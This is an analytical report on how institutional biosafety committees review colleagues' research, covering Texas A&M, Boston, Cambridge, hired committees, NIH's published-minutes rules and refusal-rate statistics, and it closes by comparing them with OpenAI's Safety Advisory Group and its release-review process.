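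He announced no changes to the biosafety committee, though the university may have made some later. His plan relied on a better officer, more training and more complete records. These would address the failures the investigation had documented, but they would not necessarily make it easier for a professor on the committee to refuse a colleague's experiment.

CDC also planned to change its inspections. Inspectors would interview more types of laboratory workers and make more visits to confirm that institutions had corrected their mistakes. They would also check occupational health records and biosafety committee minutes for unreported problems. This could make the minutes much more useful, since inspectors can compare them with records the public can't see, but it could also encourage committees to leave out awkward subjects.

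Reporting seems to have improved elsewhere after the Texas A&M case became public. Hammond told the hearing that two other institutions in Texas had since reported accidents with select agents for the first time. He also said that reports had surged nationally after April 2007, which he attributed partly to the publicity and partly to the growing number of laboratories.

National figures are consistent with this. CDC received 105 reports of possible thefts, losses or releases of select agents between 2003 and late September 2007. The hearing's chairman said that more than a third were from 2007, or roughly 35 in less than nine months, compared with about 70 in the previous four years. The monthly rate had more than doubled. New laboratories probably explain only part of the increase, because many of the NIH-funded ones were still unfinished.

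Hammond had an interest in showing that his disclosure had done some good, and two institutions are a small sample. A rise in accidents could also have contributed. But it seems more likely that laboratories chose to report more accidents than that the accident rate suddenly doubled. If reporting did change, many laboratories had probably known about earlier accidents and kept quiet, as Texas A&M had.

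## Reviewers from outside the institution: Boston, Cambridge and hired committees

Boston had a case of late reporting before Texas A&M did. In January 2005 news broke that three researchers at Boston University had caught tularemia, a bacterial disease, in the course of their work. The university had waited until six months after the first two infections to tell the city's health authority, the Boston Public Health Commission. The news increased local opposition to the university's planned National Emerging Infectious Diseases Laboratories, which would handle Ebola and other BSL-4 pathogens, according to The Scientist's *Boston to regulate research*. In September 2006 the commission adopted its own rules for such laboratories, and it amended them in 2019.

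City officials do not need a professor's vote for tenure or expect him to review their next protocol, so they should find it easier to refuse him. Hired committees, which companies supply to clinics and laboratories, are similarly detached from the applicant and are much more widespread than city review.

### A second approval in Boston

Under the Boston Public Health Commission's *Biological Laboratory Regulations* (2019), a laboratory needs an annual city permit for any work at BSL-3 or BSL-4, and for recombinant DNA work at BSL-2. This applies whether or not the laboratory takes NIH money, so a company that leaves the NIH register, as 17 did after Hammond complained about them, still needs a permit. Every permit holder must have an institutional biosafety committee and send the city its complete minutes each year. The city can reject one of the committee's community members.

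The university's committee still reviews each project first, with its collegial ties intact. Boston University's *August 2023 IBC Meeting Minutes* (2025) record that one scientist stepped aside for the vote on her own BSL-4 protocol, and her 15 fellow members all approved it. Every BSL-3 and BSL-4 project then also needs approval from the commission's executive director. For BSL-4 projects, the director first gets advice from the Boston Biosafety Committee, a group of at least seven scientists and community representatives. The regulation leaves the decision to the director, although Undark described the committee as the body that gives approval. The director also appoints the committee's members and chairs its meetings or sends a deputy.

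The city has powers that NIH lacks or doesn't use. Its inspectors can arrive without notice, and it can fine violators $1,000 a day or close a dangerous laboratory immediately. The regulation also forbids employers to punish people for objecting to work they reasonably believe violates the rules. This would arguably protect a committee member who opposed a protocol on those grounds, but it probably would not have protected someone like Thomas Jeffries at Wisconsin, who objected mainly to the danger of the research.

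The Boston City Council has a smaller role. It receives 30 days' notice of each new BSL-4 project and can raise concerns, but by 2022 it had never done so, according to Undark. Councillors have taken more interest in whether the laboratory should do BSL-4 research at all. Boston University's *NEIDL Takes Two Steps toward Full Operation* reports that a vote on an ordinance against such research went in the university's favour. The council also held a hearing on a proposed moratorium in August 2016, with about 25 spectators (Maniscalco, 2016, *City Council Meeting Discusses Proposed Level 4 Research Moratorium*).

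### What the delay buys

Kate Mellouk, who oversaw research compliance at Boston University, told Undark that the city's process could slow research and frustrate scientists. She said the local rules "don't necessarily provide any additional safety", although she described a warm relationship with the commission. Leon Bethune, a commission official, replied that his staff were working to streamline approvals. He said their more frequent inspections provided an assurance that federal oversight alone could not.

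The CDC approved BSL-4 research at the laboratory in December 2016, after more than two years of review, and only the city's approval remained, according to Boston University's *NEIDL Researchers Present Case for Next-Level Research* (2017). In late June 2017 the Boston Public Health Commission (2017) wrote that it was still working on the application. Slides from the commission (2021) date the first BSL-4 research, on the Ebola and Marburg viruses, to 2018.

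There is less evidence of a gain in safety, but the city did ask for specific precautions. Before granting the permit, the Boston Public Health Commission had to be satisfied with the facilities and plans for isolating an exposed person. At Wisconsin, NIH had found the weakness in the quarantine plan only after two accidents. Boston University might have made good arrangements without the city's prompting, but somebody outside the university checked them in advance.

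The city also reviewed work with complete DNA copies of the genomes of Risk Group 4 viruses, the kind of material that Wisconsin's committee had, on its own authority, let Yoshihiro Kawaoka use. The commission approved this work too, but recommended that training cover the serious consequences if safeguards failed or someone ignored them. Boston University answered the recommendations in 2016.

City reviewers can have their own reason to approve research. In March 2017, the university's scientists argued to the Boston Biosafety Committee that BSL-4 research would speed up treatments and vaccines and strengthen Boston as a center of biomedical research. An official in a city that prospers from biotechnology may feel some pressure to agree, though probably less than a junior professor reviewing a senior one.

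### The chimeric coronavirus

In October 2022 a British news report accused a Boston University laboratory of creating a dangerous strain of COVID-19. The laboratory's scientists had made a chimera, a virus that combines two strains, by adding the Omicron variant's spike protein to the original strain. They wanted to learn which parts of the genome affect how severe the disease is and how easily it spreads. The university's response, *NEIDL Researchers Refute UK Article about COVID Strain*, called the coverage false and said that its biosafety committee and the Boston Public Health Commission had both approved the research.

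The city's approval was probably less specific than this implies. The commission's spokesperson said the scientists submitted the approved protocol in March 2020, according to the news report *Boston University denies report lab created dangerous strain of COVID*. Omicron did not appear until late 2021. Boston University's *November 2022 IBC Meeting Minutes* (2023) show that the lead scientist proposed the chimeras in 2022, as an amendment to an existing protocol. The university's committee approved the amendment after its subcommittee on dual-use research reviewed it.

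If the city did not also see the amendment, its officials approved only a general plan for coronavirus research and never considered the chimeras. The regulation requires institutions to notify the city of any "new project or program" and does not mention amendments, although the commission's separate guidelines may. When the dispute began, the commission started rechecking the application to confirm that the scientists had followed their protocol.

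Offord reported in *US Agency to Look into Project on Modified Coronavirus* that NIAID, NIH's infectious disease institute, had not known about the chimeric virus. Emily Erbelding, a NIAID official, said the university should have discussed the experiments with the agency beforehand. The research team's director replied that NIAID had not funded that part of the work, but admitted that the rules were "a murky world". Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in the New York Times that federal guidance was vague about what scientists must disclose after their funding begins, and that officials did not generally apply it to experiments conceived after that point.

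That December a university spokesperson said NIH had found that its grants policy did not cover the research, because the university had funded it (Tin (2022), in *Alexander Tin's notes*). The NIH Guidelines required the university's committee to review the research regardless of who funded it. So that committee and its subcommittee are the only reviewers known to have considered the chimeras before the dispute.

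The committee returned to the subject in November. At the chair's request, the scientist had updated his protocol to name the genes he had exchanged. The chair told members that the update was meant to clarify the genetic changes and whether they affected the scientist's earlier answers about dual use. It is a little worrying that the chair needed to ask this months after the approval, though the chair may simply have wanted a better record once the press was interested. The subcommittee again decided that the work fell outside the federal dual-use rules, and the committee gave conditional approval by 17 votes to none.

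The subcommittee decided that this was not gain-of-function research because the chimeras were less harmful than "the parental viruses". This reasoning had a gap, because there were two parental viruses, and a chimera could be milder than the original strain but still more dangerous than Omicron. The minutes contain no figures for either comparison. The committee also told the scientist to leave his results out of the amendment. That is reasonable for a document that describes planned work, but it makes the subcommittee's conclusion harder to check.

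Outsiders can at least see the gap, because Boston University was already posting all its minutes voluntarily, years before NIH required it.

The city may have even less say over similar experiments now. Boston University's *January 2025 IBC Meeting Minutes* (2025) record that NIH and the CDC had reclassified the COVID-19 virus as a BSL-2 pathogen and researchers would have to amend their protocols to match. The executive director's power to approve individual projects covers BSL-3 and BSL-4. If the university repeated the 2022 experiment at BSL-2, it would probably need only its annual permit, plus a notice to the city if the work counted as a new project.

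### Community members in practice

NIH requires unaffiliated members so that the public has a voice, but Undark found that they were often scientists or biosafety experts. Zach Adelman, the former chair at Virginia Tech, doubted that any committee had fulfilled NIH's purpose. Expertise helps members ask better questions. At a Columbia University meeting that Undark observed, a community member with a background in clinical research questioned whether a laboratory that wanted to study both SARS and MERS could keep the two viruses apart. But a scientist from another institution may share the applicant's views about which risks are acceptable.

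In 1976, during the controversy over Harvard's planned genetics laboratory, Cambridge convened a review board that included a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company, an urban development scholar and a physician. None of its members had done biological research, according to Cambridge Day. They heard both sides and unanimously recommended that the research proceed under safeguards adapted from NIH's. The city council made the recommendations law the next year. The outcome suggests that laypeople won't necessarily block research that alarms their neighbours, but the board only had to consider general policy, not judge technical protocols.

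A permanent committee now issues the city's permits. Under the City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (1993), its members are the health commissioner, the head of the city's health policy board (either can send someone else) and at least three people appointed by the city manager. Every new applicant must present to the committee, according to the Cambridge Public Health Department's *Laboratory Biosafety*. The city also offers free training to residents about to join an institution's committee.

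Sam Lipson, who chairs the Cambridge committee, told Undark about two people who had handed out flyers that wrongly warned of bioweapons research near MIT. He explained the city's rules to them and invited them to join a biosafety committee. They declined, and he never heard from them again. He saw this as a success for openness, and it may well have been, but reassuring worried residents is different from finding unsafe experiments.

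Boston's rules require one public committee meeting a year. Boston University's *September 2024 IBC Meeting Minutes* (2025) list 22 guests at that year's public meeting. Six were from Harvard and one was from the Boston Public Health Commission. The list gives no affiliation for the other 15, so it is unclear whether any local residents came.

### Committees for hire

Many clinics that test gene therapies or mRNA vaccines need a biosafety committee's approval but have nobody qualified to serve on one. Undark reported in March 2022 that three companies ran more than 1,000 committees, in an industry about six years old. *Highlighting the Growing Importance of Institutional Biosafety Committees in Clinical Research* (Kavanagh, 2022) reports that more than 2,700 committees were registered with NIH that August. The three companies ran more than a third of the total, though each clinic's committee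 counts separately even if the same experts serve on hundreds of them.

Chris Jenkins started one of these companies, Clinical Biosafety Services, with a single client in 2017. Five years later it had 37 full-time employees and more than 500 committees, or about 14 for each employee. Clients paid around $6,000 a year, and committee members received about $150 a meeting. Another company, Advarra, aimed to review proposals within six business days. It contracted a core group of experts to sit on hundreds of committees and kept a network of community members in every major US city to call on at short notice.

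These experts have little reason to defer to a clinic's senior physician, who has no influence over their careers. They may also know the product better than a local professor would, because they have already reviewed it for other clinics. Trials usually take place at BSL-1 or BSL-2, and the committee mostly asks practical questions about needles, spills and waste. But an expert who misjudges a product could repeat the mistake at every clinic that uses it, and someone in another state may not know that a clinic's staff ignore its written procedures. NIH is also less likely to catch an error now, because it stopped registering individual gene transfer trials in 2019. WCG's *Institutional Biosafety Committee Review for Genetically Modified Vaccines and Gene Transfer Products* acknowledges that this made each committee more responsible for getting the review right.

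Critics told Undark that a company known for refusing proposals could lose business. Daniel Eisenman, who directs Advarra's biosafety services, replied that compensation does not depend on the committee's decision, and that rubber-stamping would damage the company's reputation.

His point about compensation only partly answers the criticism. A reviewer may earn the same fee for a refusal, but the client can still take its next study elsewhere. According to WCG, institutions choose which committee reviews a study, and some keep both a hired committee and their own. Kavanagh, who works for WCG, writes that a trial's commercial sponsor, the company waiting for approval, often pays all the costs of the service.

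Reputation could be a stronger safeguard, but only if clients can recognize a bad review. They will quickly notice a slow or expensive one. They may never notice a careless one, because most careless approvals do no harm. A hospital with its own biosafety staff might spot the problem, but many clinics hire a committee precisely because they have no such staff. (AI companies that engage outside evaluators raise a similar question about who can judge the evaluators' work.)

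David Gillum wondered whether hired committees truly represented the institution and the community. He said companies had asked him to serve as a community member even though he was a prominent biosafety expert. He still thought the committees met NIH's requirements.

Eisenman said that Advarra's oversight was as good as a university's or better. Neither Undark nor Kavanagh gives accident or refusal rates that could test this claim. A large clinical trial would allow a fairly good comparison, because the same product goes to many clinics, some with faculty committees and others with hired ones. Researchers could compare what precautions each committee demanded and how many spills and needle injuries followed. If the hired committees consistently demanded less at similar clinics and more accidents followed, weaker review would be the most likely cause.

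## What published minutes show about how often committees refuse

Texas A&M University's biosafety committee in College Station voted on 40 proposals between June and October 2025 and refused none of them. That record could come from a committee that deferred to its colleagues, or from a strict one whose staff made applicants fix their proposals before the meeting. The minutes contain some good clues about which explanation is closer to the truth, and anyone can now read them online without spending months requesting them, as Edward Hammond did.

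### The duty to publish

On 28 March 2025, NIH (2025) announced that institutions must post their biosafety committees' minutes online, in a notice that called the committees a "critical linchpin" of safe research. Institutions have to post each meeting's minutes as soon as the committee has approved them and any permitted redactions are made. NIH also publishes contact details for each committee's chair and biosafety officer, so readers who can't find the minutes know whom to ask. The notice does not mention any checks on whether institutions comply.

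Hammond's comparison of grants with minutes was weakened because most committees did not routinely name the organisms they had discussed. NIH's *Institutional Biosafety Committee Meeting Minutes Template and Points to Consider* (2025) bars institutions from blacking out the organisms in a project if they are already public knowledge, for example from a grant database, even if they are select agents. Institutions also may not black out the names of committee members or principal investigators. The minutes need not attribute remarks to individuals. This probably helps members speak freely, but it also means readers can't tell whether junior members go quiet when a department head applies.

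The template is optional and gives three example motions: to approve a proposal as it is, to approve it subject to changes, and to postpone it until the investigator supplies more information. None of the examples is a motion to refuse. Committees can still refuse, and NIH did not present the list as complete, but a chair who works from the template will probably think of postponement first.

The template that NIH (2026) would make compulsory under its draft policy has the same three motions. Institutions would have to post minutes on their own websites even if a hired committee did the review, and NIH wants the minutes to stay there for at least five years. It also recommends that committees do business only when an unaffiliated member is present.

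The draft would change which decisions the full committee makes. According to NIH, the new rules would no longer cover genetically modified plants, or plant diseases that don't affect people. One or a few members could approve some other work on the committee's behalf, including research with unmodified Risk Group 2 organisms, altered Risk Group 1 organisms, well-characterized cell lines and toxins that are not select agents. The full committee would receive a list of these approvals for its minutes. Full committees might then refuse a larger share of proposals simply because they no longer reviewed the easiest cases, and anyone comparing refusal rates before and after the change would have to allow for this.

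The draft would also give local committees some discretion over more dangerous work. They now need NIH's permission to lower the containment for any project. A committee could instead lower it without asking for Risk Group 2 organisms, and for a more dangerous organism if NIH had already approved lower containment for it. Wisconsin's committee would still have had to ask NIH about Yoshihiro Kawaoka's Ebola DNA, but a later committee might not have to ask about a similar request from an equally prominent scientist.

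Some of the hardest judgments may move to other bodies. The July 2026 policy on dangerous gain-of-function research calls for institutions to set up a new review structure, according to Mondaq, and it is not clear how much of that review will appear in biosafety committees' minutes. NIH is continuing to pause research that may fall under the ban until the agency sets its own requirements.

The draft also takes up the no-fault reporting that witnesses recommended to Congress in 2007. Institutions could send confidential reports of near misses to a new national data center, and NIH would not use them for enforcement or funding decisions unless the incident had infected someone or released something into the environment.

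None of this would take effect until six months after NIH publishes the final policy, so committees will work under the current rules until at least spring 2027.

### Five months of votes at Texas A&M

Nobody seems to have published a systematic analysis of the new minutes yet. The count below covers five monthly meetings at Texas A&M University, beginning with the June meeting recorded in *Institutional Biosafety Committee Meeting Minutes* (2025). It includes every vote on a particular scientist's work, whether a new protocol, a renewal, an amendment or a change raised under old business. It leaves out procedural motions and votes on policies, accident reports and earlier minutes.

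| 2025 meeting | Approved | Approved with stated conditions | Postponed | Refused | Votes against | Abstentions | Recusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 June | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 23 July | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 27 August | 13 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 24 September | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 22 October | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 36 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 10 | 4 |

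This small count comes from one committee and doesn't represent committees in general. Texas A&M is a large university with an unusually painful history in biosafety, and it has many biosafety staff. Fifteen of them attended the August meeting, as many as there were voting members. The count might be very different at a small college with one part-time biosafety officer.

The division between the first two columns is also a little arbitrary. Every approval at Texas A&M depends on the chair or the biosafety staff confirming that people have completed their training, that the laboratory meets the containment standard and that the investigator has made any necessary changes. The second column counts only the approvals where the committee wrote down a specific requirement.

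Members cast 541 votes for the motions and 4 against. Five of the 40 decisions were about handling pathogens above ordinary BSL-2, and all four votes against were on three of those five. This pattern suggests that at least some members were paying attention to risk, because members who voted yes out of habit or politeness would have had no particular reason to object only to the most dangerous work.

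One of these dissents was against a request from the vice chair, Kurt Zuelke, to let people work with African swine fever virus at the laboratory bench without respirators. He pointed out that the virus does not infect humans and that all the work would take place in safety cabinets or similar equipment. He stepped aside for the vote, and his colleagues approved the request 12 to 1, according to the July minutes. Whatever the dissenter's reason, one member was willing to oppose the vice chair in a meeting open to the public.

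Zuelke had also recused himself in June, when the committee approved his research on Japanese encephalitis virus. Kevin Myles made the other two recusals, both in October. He sat out the votes on his own work on gene drives in mosquitoes and on a proposal by Zach Adelman, the former chair at Virginia Tech, to engineer flies whose larvae can digest plastic. The minutes do not give Myles's reason for the second recusal, but he evidently did not limit his recusals to his own projects.

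Recusal only keeps the applicant from voting, and the remaining members still have to judge someone they work with every month. Virginia Tech asks anyone with a conflict to leave the meeting for the final discussion and vote, which should make frank criticism a bit easier. The minutes that record this rule list nineteen voting members present at the start of the meeting, so the committee could easily spare one or two.

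Conflicts of interest are harder for a small committee to handle. At Texas A&M University–San Antonio, a separate campus, the chair declared a conflict in June 2025 because the protocol under discussion was the chair's own. The one-page minutes record an attendance of seven. The work was outside the NIH Guidelines, so the federal conflict rule may not have applied, but the other members might understandably have been reluctant to challenge their chair.

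### What happens outside the meeting

The College Station committee votes quickly. Its five meetings lasted six hours and 18 minutes in total, which is less than ten minutes for each of the 40 votes, even counting the time members spent on accident reports and other business. According to the August minutes, the committee approved nine proposals in the 38 minutes between two members' departures.

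Nobody can assess a protocol from scratch in four minutes, so the members and staff either did most of the work beforehand or didn't do it at all. The first is much more likely here, because the minutes list specific precautions for each project, including how long to soak a surface in bleach and what to do if an infected tick goes missing. But many of those details could have come from the applicant's own form, and the minutes don't show which precautions the investigator proposed and which a reviewer required.

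Most submissions never reach a vote. Over the same five reporting periods, the chair approved 549 submissions on the committee's behalf after staff had processed them, or nearly 14 for every proposal the members voted on. Many were trivial, such as a change of room or a new student on the project, but they could also include new applications for research with genetically unaltered organisms or for genetic work that the Guidelines exempt. The committee does vote on some research with unaltered organisms, including Zuelke's encephalitis virus, so it apparently reserves at least some of the dangerous cases for a vote.

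A chair who approves submissions alone is more exposed to pressure from colleagues than a committee is, as North Carolina State's junior chair was in 2004. At College Station, staff read each submission first. Members are encouraged in the minutes to look up the approved submissions afterwards, but there is no record of how many do. The figure of 549 can't be used to estimate how often the chair refuses, because it includes only submissions that the chair approved.

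### The horses and the mosquitoes

In the table, the September decision on Madariaga virus is just one more approval. It was actually the end of a four-month delay.

Tereza Magalhaes wanted to infect horses with the virus, a Risk Group 3 agent, to study how it builds up in their blood and how mosquitoes transmit it. The work would involve both large, easily frightened animals and mosquitoes that could carry a dangerous infection out of the building. In May the committee postponed her amendment.

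The research team then ran a pilot study in the facility without any infectious material. Several committee members visited to see the changes to the horses' pens and ask how the researchers would handle the animals and feed the mosquitoes. The biosafety officer and the facility's leaders consulted people who did similar work elsewhere. The biosafety officer and a veterinarian, both experienced with horses, clarified what training and supervision the staff would need.

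When the amendment came back, the members again discussed the risks of working with horses and the measures to stop infected insects from escaping. They approved it by 12 votes to 1, with two abstentions. The minutes do not record why the other three did not support it.

The members weren't only trying to please Magalhaes, since they could have approved her amendment in May with much less trouble for everyone. But the delay doesn't show that they would have refused her. The university had already certified its high-containment animal facilities, and once the committee had asked for a pilot study and site visits, everybody involved was working towards an approval. The committee would have faced a harder test if the pilot had gone badly and Magalhaes had still wanted to proceed.

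### Why there may be nothing to refuse

When staff correct more proposals before the meeting, fewer bad ones reach a vote. A refusal rate of zero could therefore come from either an excellent system or a useless one.

Michigan State University leaves more of this editing in the public record. Its *Institutional Biosafety Committee Meeting* (2025) records that in July 2025 the committee "approved with edits" a registration and asked the investigator to clarify several points. At that meeting, the committee asked applicants to name the species and strain of a virus, to add protective lids to a centrifuge if it would be used to spin virus, and to take a fluorescent protein off a form because it wasn't hazardous. Texas A&M's staff may well settle points like these before the meeting. If so, it has fewer conditional approvals because of when the corrections happen, and the difference isn't evidence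 of how strict they are.

A committee can also impose conditions instead of refusing. In July, Abhishek Jain asked the College Station committee to let him infect cells with the COVID-19 virus in a small device fed by a pump. Members were concerned that part of the apparatus would be outside the primary containment. They approved the work by 11 votes to 2, with one abstention, on condition that the biosafety staff approve a containment system. Nobody had chosen a system yet, so the committee in effect left the final decision to the staff. The two opponents may have preferred to wait until they had seen the solution, as the committee had done with the horses.

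There is a reasonable case for this approach, since a safety professional can judge a piece of equipment better than 14 people on a video call. It also spares the professors an awkward confrontation with a colleague. Whether it works depends on how free the staff feel to refuse that colleague.

Sometimes a condition is enough to stop the work. In June the committee approved Dzmitry Kurouski's plan to work with mouse prion protein, a misfolding protein related to the one behind mad cow disease, on the condition that a separate laboratory be certified first. In August he submitted a revision under which the protein would only be stored. The minutes don't explain why. The table lists these decisions as a conditional approval and an approval, although in practice the committee had not allowed the experiment to begin.

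Applicants can also drop a proposal after a postponement, in which case the committee never has to refuse it and it need not appear in the minutes again. In August the members unanimously postponed Arum Han's request to use harmless viral carriers fitted with coronavirus spike proteins, because they wanted to know exactly which spike proteins his collaborator would supply. The request did not return for a vote in September or October, though Han may only have needed more time.

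Finally, much of this research is not very dangerous. Six of the 40 votes were about crop plants, their relatives or their diseases, and another three were about fruit flies. Two were for teaching laboratories, and a committee would rarely have reason to stop students from working with ordinary laboratory bacteria.

This makes the absence of refusals much less suspicious, but it doesn't rule out deference. Staff might press a new assistant professor for changes they would never ask of a dean. The committee might approve a senior scientist's proposal with a condition when it would postpone a similar one from a junior scientist. This deference would occur before the final votes, which would look the same with or without it.

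### What zero out of forty means

A committee with a run of approvals may still refuse some proposals. There is a simple way to work out how much can be concluded from such a run.

Suppose a committee refuses a proportion *p* of the proposals it votes on, and each decision is independent of the others. The chance that it refuses none of *n* proposals is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual convention is to set this chance to 5 percent and solve for *p*, which gives the highest refusal rate still reasonably compatible with seeing no refusals. The answer is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

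With 40 decisions, the upper bound on the refusal rate is about 3/40, or 7.5 percent (7.2 percent by exact calculation). So a committee that refuses one proposal in 14 on average could have refused none in these five months.

Even this bound is slightly too precise, because the decisions weren't fully independent. The same people made all of them, and three investigators came back with changes to protocols the committee had already considered during the period. Counting each protocol once leaves 36 decisions and raises the bound to 8.3 percent. The bound also applies only to the College Station committee, and only if it kept receiving similar proposals and treating them the same way.

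Showing that the refusal rate was below 1 percent would take about 300 decisions in a row without a refusal. At eight votes a month, Texas A&M would need a little over three years to make that many.

More data would give a better estimate of the refusal rate, but it matters more how many of the proposals deserved to be refused. Suppose that one in 50 of the proposals that reached a vote was unacceptable, and that the committee refused every one of those. It would still have a 45 percent chance of getting through 40 proposals without a refusal, because no unacceptable one had come up. A committee that deferred to everybody would have a 100 percent chance. An absence of refusals is therefore only modest evidence that a committee is deferential.

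GAO's 1987 survey has the same problem. Nearly all public-sector chairs said their committees rarely if ever denied approval, but GAO had no independent judgment of the proposals either, so its figure doesn't show whether the committees were too lenient or had little to refuse.

### How to look for deference

The most direct way to test for deference is to remove the applicants' names from a sample of protocols, send them to a committee at another university, and compare the precautions that the two committees demanded. If the home committee was consistently more lenient, and especially if the gap was wider for famous scientists, deference would be a likely explanation.

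In *Reliability of Protocol Reviews for Animal Research* (2001), Scott Plous and Harold Herzog took 150 protocols that animal research committees at 50 American universities and colleges had already reviewed, and had a committee from another institution review each one again. The two committees agreed no more often than they would have by chance.

This result is alarming for anyone who relies on committee review, but it is not necessarily evidence of deference. Two committees could disagree this much because each applied vague standards inconsistently. If deference were the cause, the home committee should more often be the lenient one. Even then, it might have a good reason to be lenient, since it knows the laboratory and its staff. The comparison between famous and obscure applicants is important because local knowledge should help a committee judge both, whereas deference should mainly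 benefit the famous ones.

Animal research committees have a similar membership. Lawrence Hansen, Justin Goodman and Alka Chandna reported in *Analysis of Animal Research Ethics Committee Membership at American Institutions* (2012) that most committee members at leading institutions were animal researchers. Goodman and Chandna worked for PETA, which campaigns against animal experiments, but a membership list is fairly easy to check. The finding shows that members had an opportunity to favour their own profession, but not how often they did so.

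The new minutes make another test possible without anyone's cooperation. Because institutions can't redact the investigators' names, a researcher could look up each applicant's rank and grant income, then see whether senior people received fewer conditions and postponements. The researcher would have to compare projects with similar organisms and biosafety levels, because senior scientists may propose more dangerous work. They may also have experienced staff who write better applications, which would lead to fewer conditions even without deference.

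Such a study would need minutes from many meetings. At Texas A&M, 4 of the 40 votes, or 10 percent, ended in a stated condition or a postponement. Suppose the true figure was 10 percent for junior scientists and 5 percent for senior ones, which would be a serious disparity. By a standard calculation, a researcher would need about 430 proposals from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. The College Station committee would take about nine years to review that many, so the study would have to combine dozens of committees. That wasn't practical when Hammond was sending faxes, but it may be now. The variety of formats would make the work harder, and a compulsory template would help.

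Public minutes still leave out the conversations in which deference would be easiest to see. On 19 September 2025, the College Station committee met in closed session to consider an investigation into an adverse event in May, and approved corrective actions for the scientist responsible for the project. The public minutes of the next regular meeting cover this in a few lines and do not name the scientist. The committee may have had good reasons to protect the scientist's privacy, but the session was one of the few occasions when members had to decide what to do about a colleague after something had gone wrong.

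A university could more easily check its own committee for deference. Before each meeting, members could privately record whether they would approve each proposal, what containment they would require and how confident they were. Somebody outside the committee would then compare these answers with the votes. Some difference would be healthy, since members often change their minds for good reasons after a discussion. But if members tended to raise their doubts about junior scientists' proposals at the meeting and drop equally strong doubts about senior scientists' proposals before the vote, that would be very hard to explain without deference.

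## OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and its record of delays and refusals

Like Texas A&M's biosafety committee, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has employees review their colleagues' work. It assesses whether new models are too dangerous to release and advises the company's executives. The Texas A&M committee's votes are public, but OpenAI has no duty to publish its group's votes. In 2026 OpenAI paused training, restricted one model and shelved another. Its announcements don't make clear what part the group played in these decisions.

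### Who sits on the group and who can overrule it

The group works under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on models that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The policy focuses on models' ability to help make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and speed up AI research. Each ability has two thresholds. A model at the High threshold could significantly increase an existing danger, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical threshold could create a new kind of threat, and OpenAI must have safeguards even while developing it.

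OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the group's members and chair and can renew the members' one-year terms. The chair makes any final decision the group needs. The framework does not name the members or give their number, but OpenAI has described them as "internal safety leaders" from different parts of the company. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that several senior safety staff had recently left as of August 2026, including the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke. It is not clear whether any of them belonged to the group.

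Before a release, staff test the model's capabilities and report the results to the group. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold, and can ask for deeper tests if it isn't sure. If the model has crossed one, staff write a second report on how the model could cause severe harm, what safeguards they plan, how well those work and what risk remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and recommend stronger ones or different conditions.

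These options are close to the three example motions in NIH's template for biosafety minutes, and neither list includes an outright refusal. The group could presumably achieve the same result by continuing to find the safeguards inadequate. But OpenAI also wants the group's recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. That is reasonable advice for reviewers who need their colleagues' cooperation, though it probably also makes them more likely to add a condition when they might otherwise have advised against a release.

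The Safety Advisory Group decides a few questions itself, such as whether the framework covers a particular model, but it only advises on releases. Leadership makes the final decision and can reject the group's recommendation. It can also act without hearing from the group, and OpenAI states explicitly that the group cannot "filibuster".

The board of directors oversees leadership and can reverse its decisions. The board's Safety and Security Committee reviews decisions and can demand reports from executives. When OpenAI created the committee in 2024, it announced that the members included some of the company's own technical leaders, such as the heads of preparedness and safety systems. Later that year, the company made the committee an independent oversight body with the authority to delay launches, according to Peters in *OpenAI is launching an 'independent' safety board*. Quartz reported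 that the committee could also approve the risk assessments behind a launch. Directors are less likely than employees to defer to a close colleague, but they depend heavily on what executives tell them.

### What OpenAI publishes

OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning internally. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for highly sensitive information. OpenAI publishes the main test results and its reasons for releasing a model, usually in a document called a system card. The framework does not commit the company to publishing anything about the group's meetings, votes or dissent.

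In the system card for its 2025 models o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI wrote that the Safety Advisory Group had reviewed the test results and determined that neither model reached the High threshold in any category. This is evidence that the group was active, but it does not show whether the members agreed.

OpenAI publishes more technical detail about what it reviews than most universities do. A system card can contain dozens of test results, whereas biosafety minutes often give only a short description of an experiment. An outside specialist can judge from the card whether the tests were any good, but not whether the reviewers asked hard questions about them. Biosafety minutes more often show whether the reviewers asked hard questions, but give too little detail for a specialist to judge the experiment itself.

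OpenAI could close much of this gap with little effort by publishing, for each major release, the group's recommendation, the number of members who disagreed, and whether leadership followed the advice. Publishing this information would not help anyone build a weapon. It would reveal any case in which executives overruled their own experts, which may give executives a reason not to want it.

OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. It commits OpenAI to documenting why a model's remaining risks are acceptable, and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations inform that justification. It refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who decides on releases, so the group was still advisory.

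### Compared with a biosafety committee

The table compares the two kinds of body, and its last column gives a rough judgment of how each difference affects a reviewer's temptation to approve.

| | Biosafety committee | Safety Advisory Group | Pull to approve at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | Mostly the applicant's, with at least two outsiders | The applicant's | Stronger |
| Experts | Few, and they often know the applicant | Few, and they work for the same company | Similar |
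| Information | The investigator's own protocol | Reports by the company's staff | Probably a little weaker |
| Money | Rarely a direct stake in the experiment | Often shares in the company | Stronger |
| Authority | Work cannot start without approval | Leadership can reject the advice | Unclear |
| Position | Some members have tenure | Leadership appoints members each year | Usually stronger |
| Caseload | Many protocols | A few large decisions | Unclear |
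| Minutes | Public | No duty to publish | Stronger |

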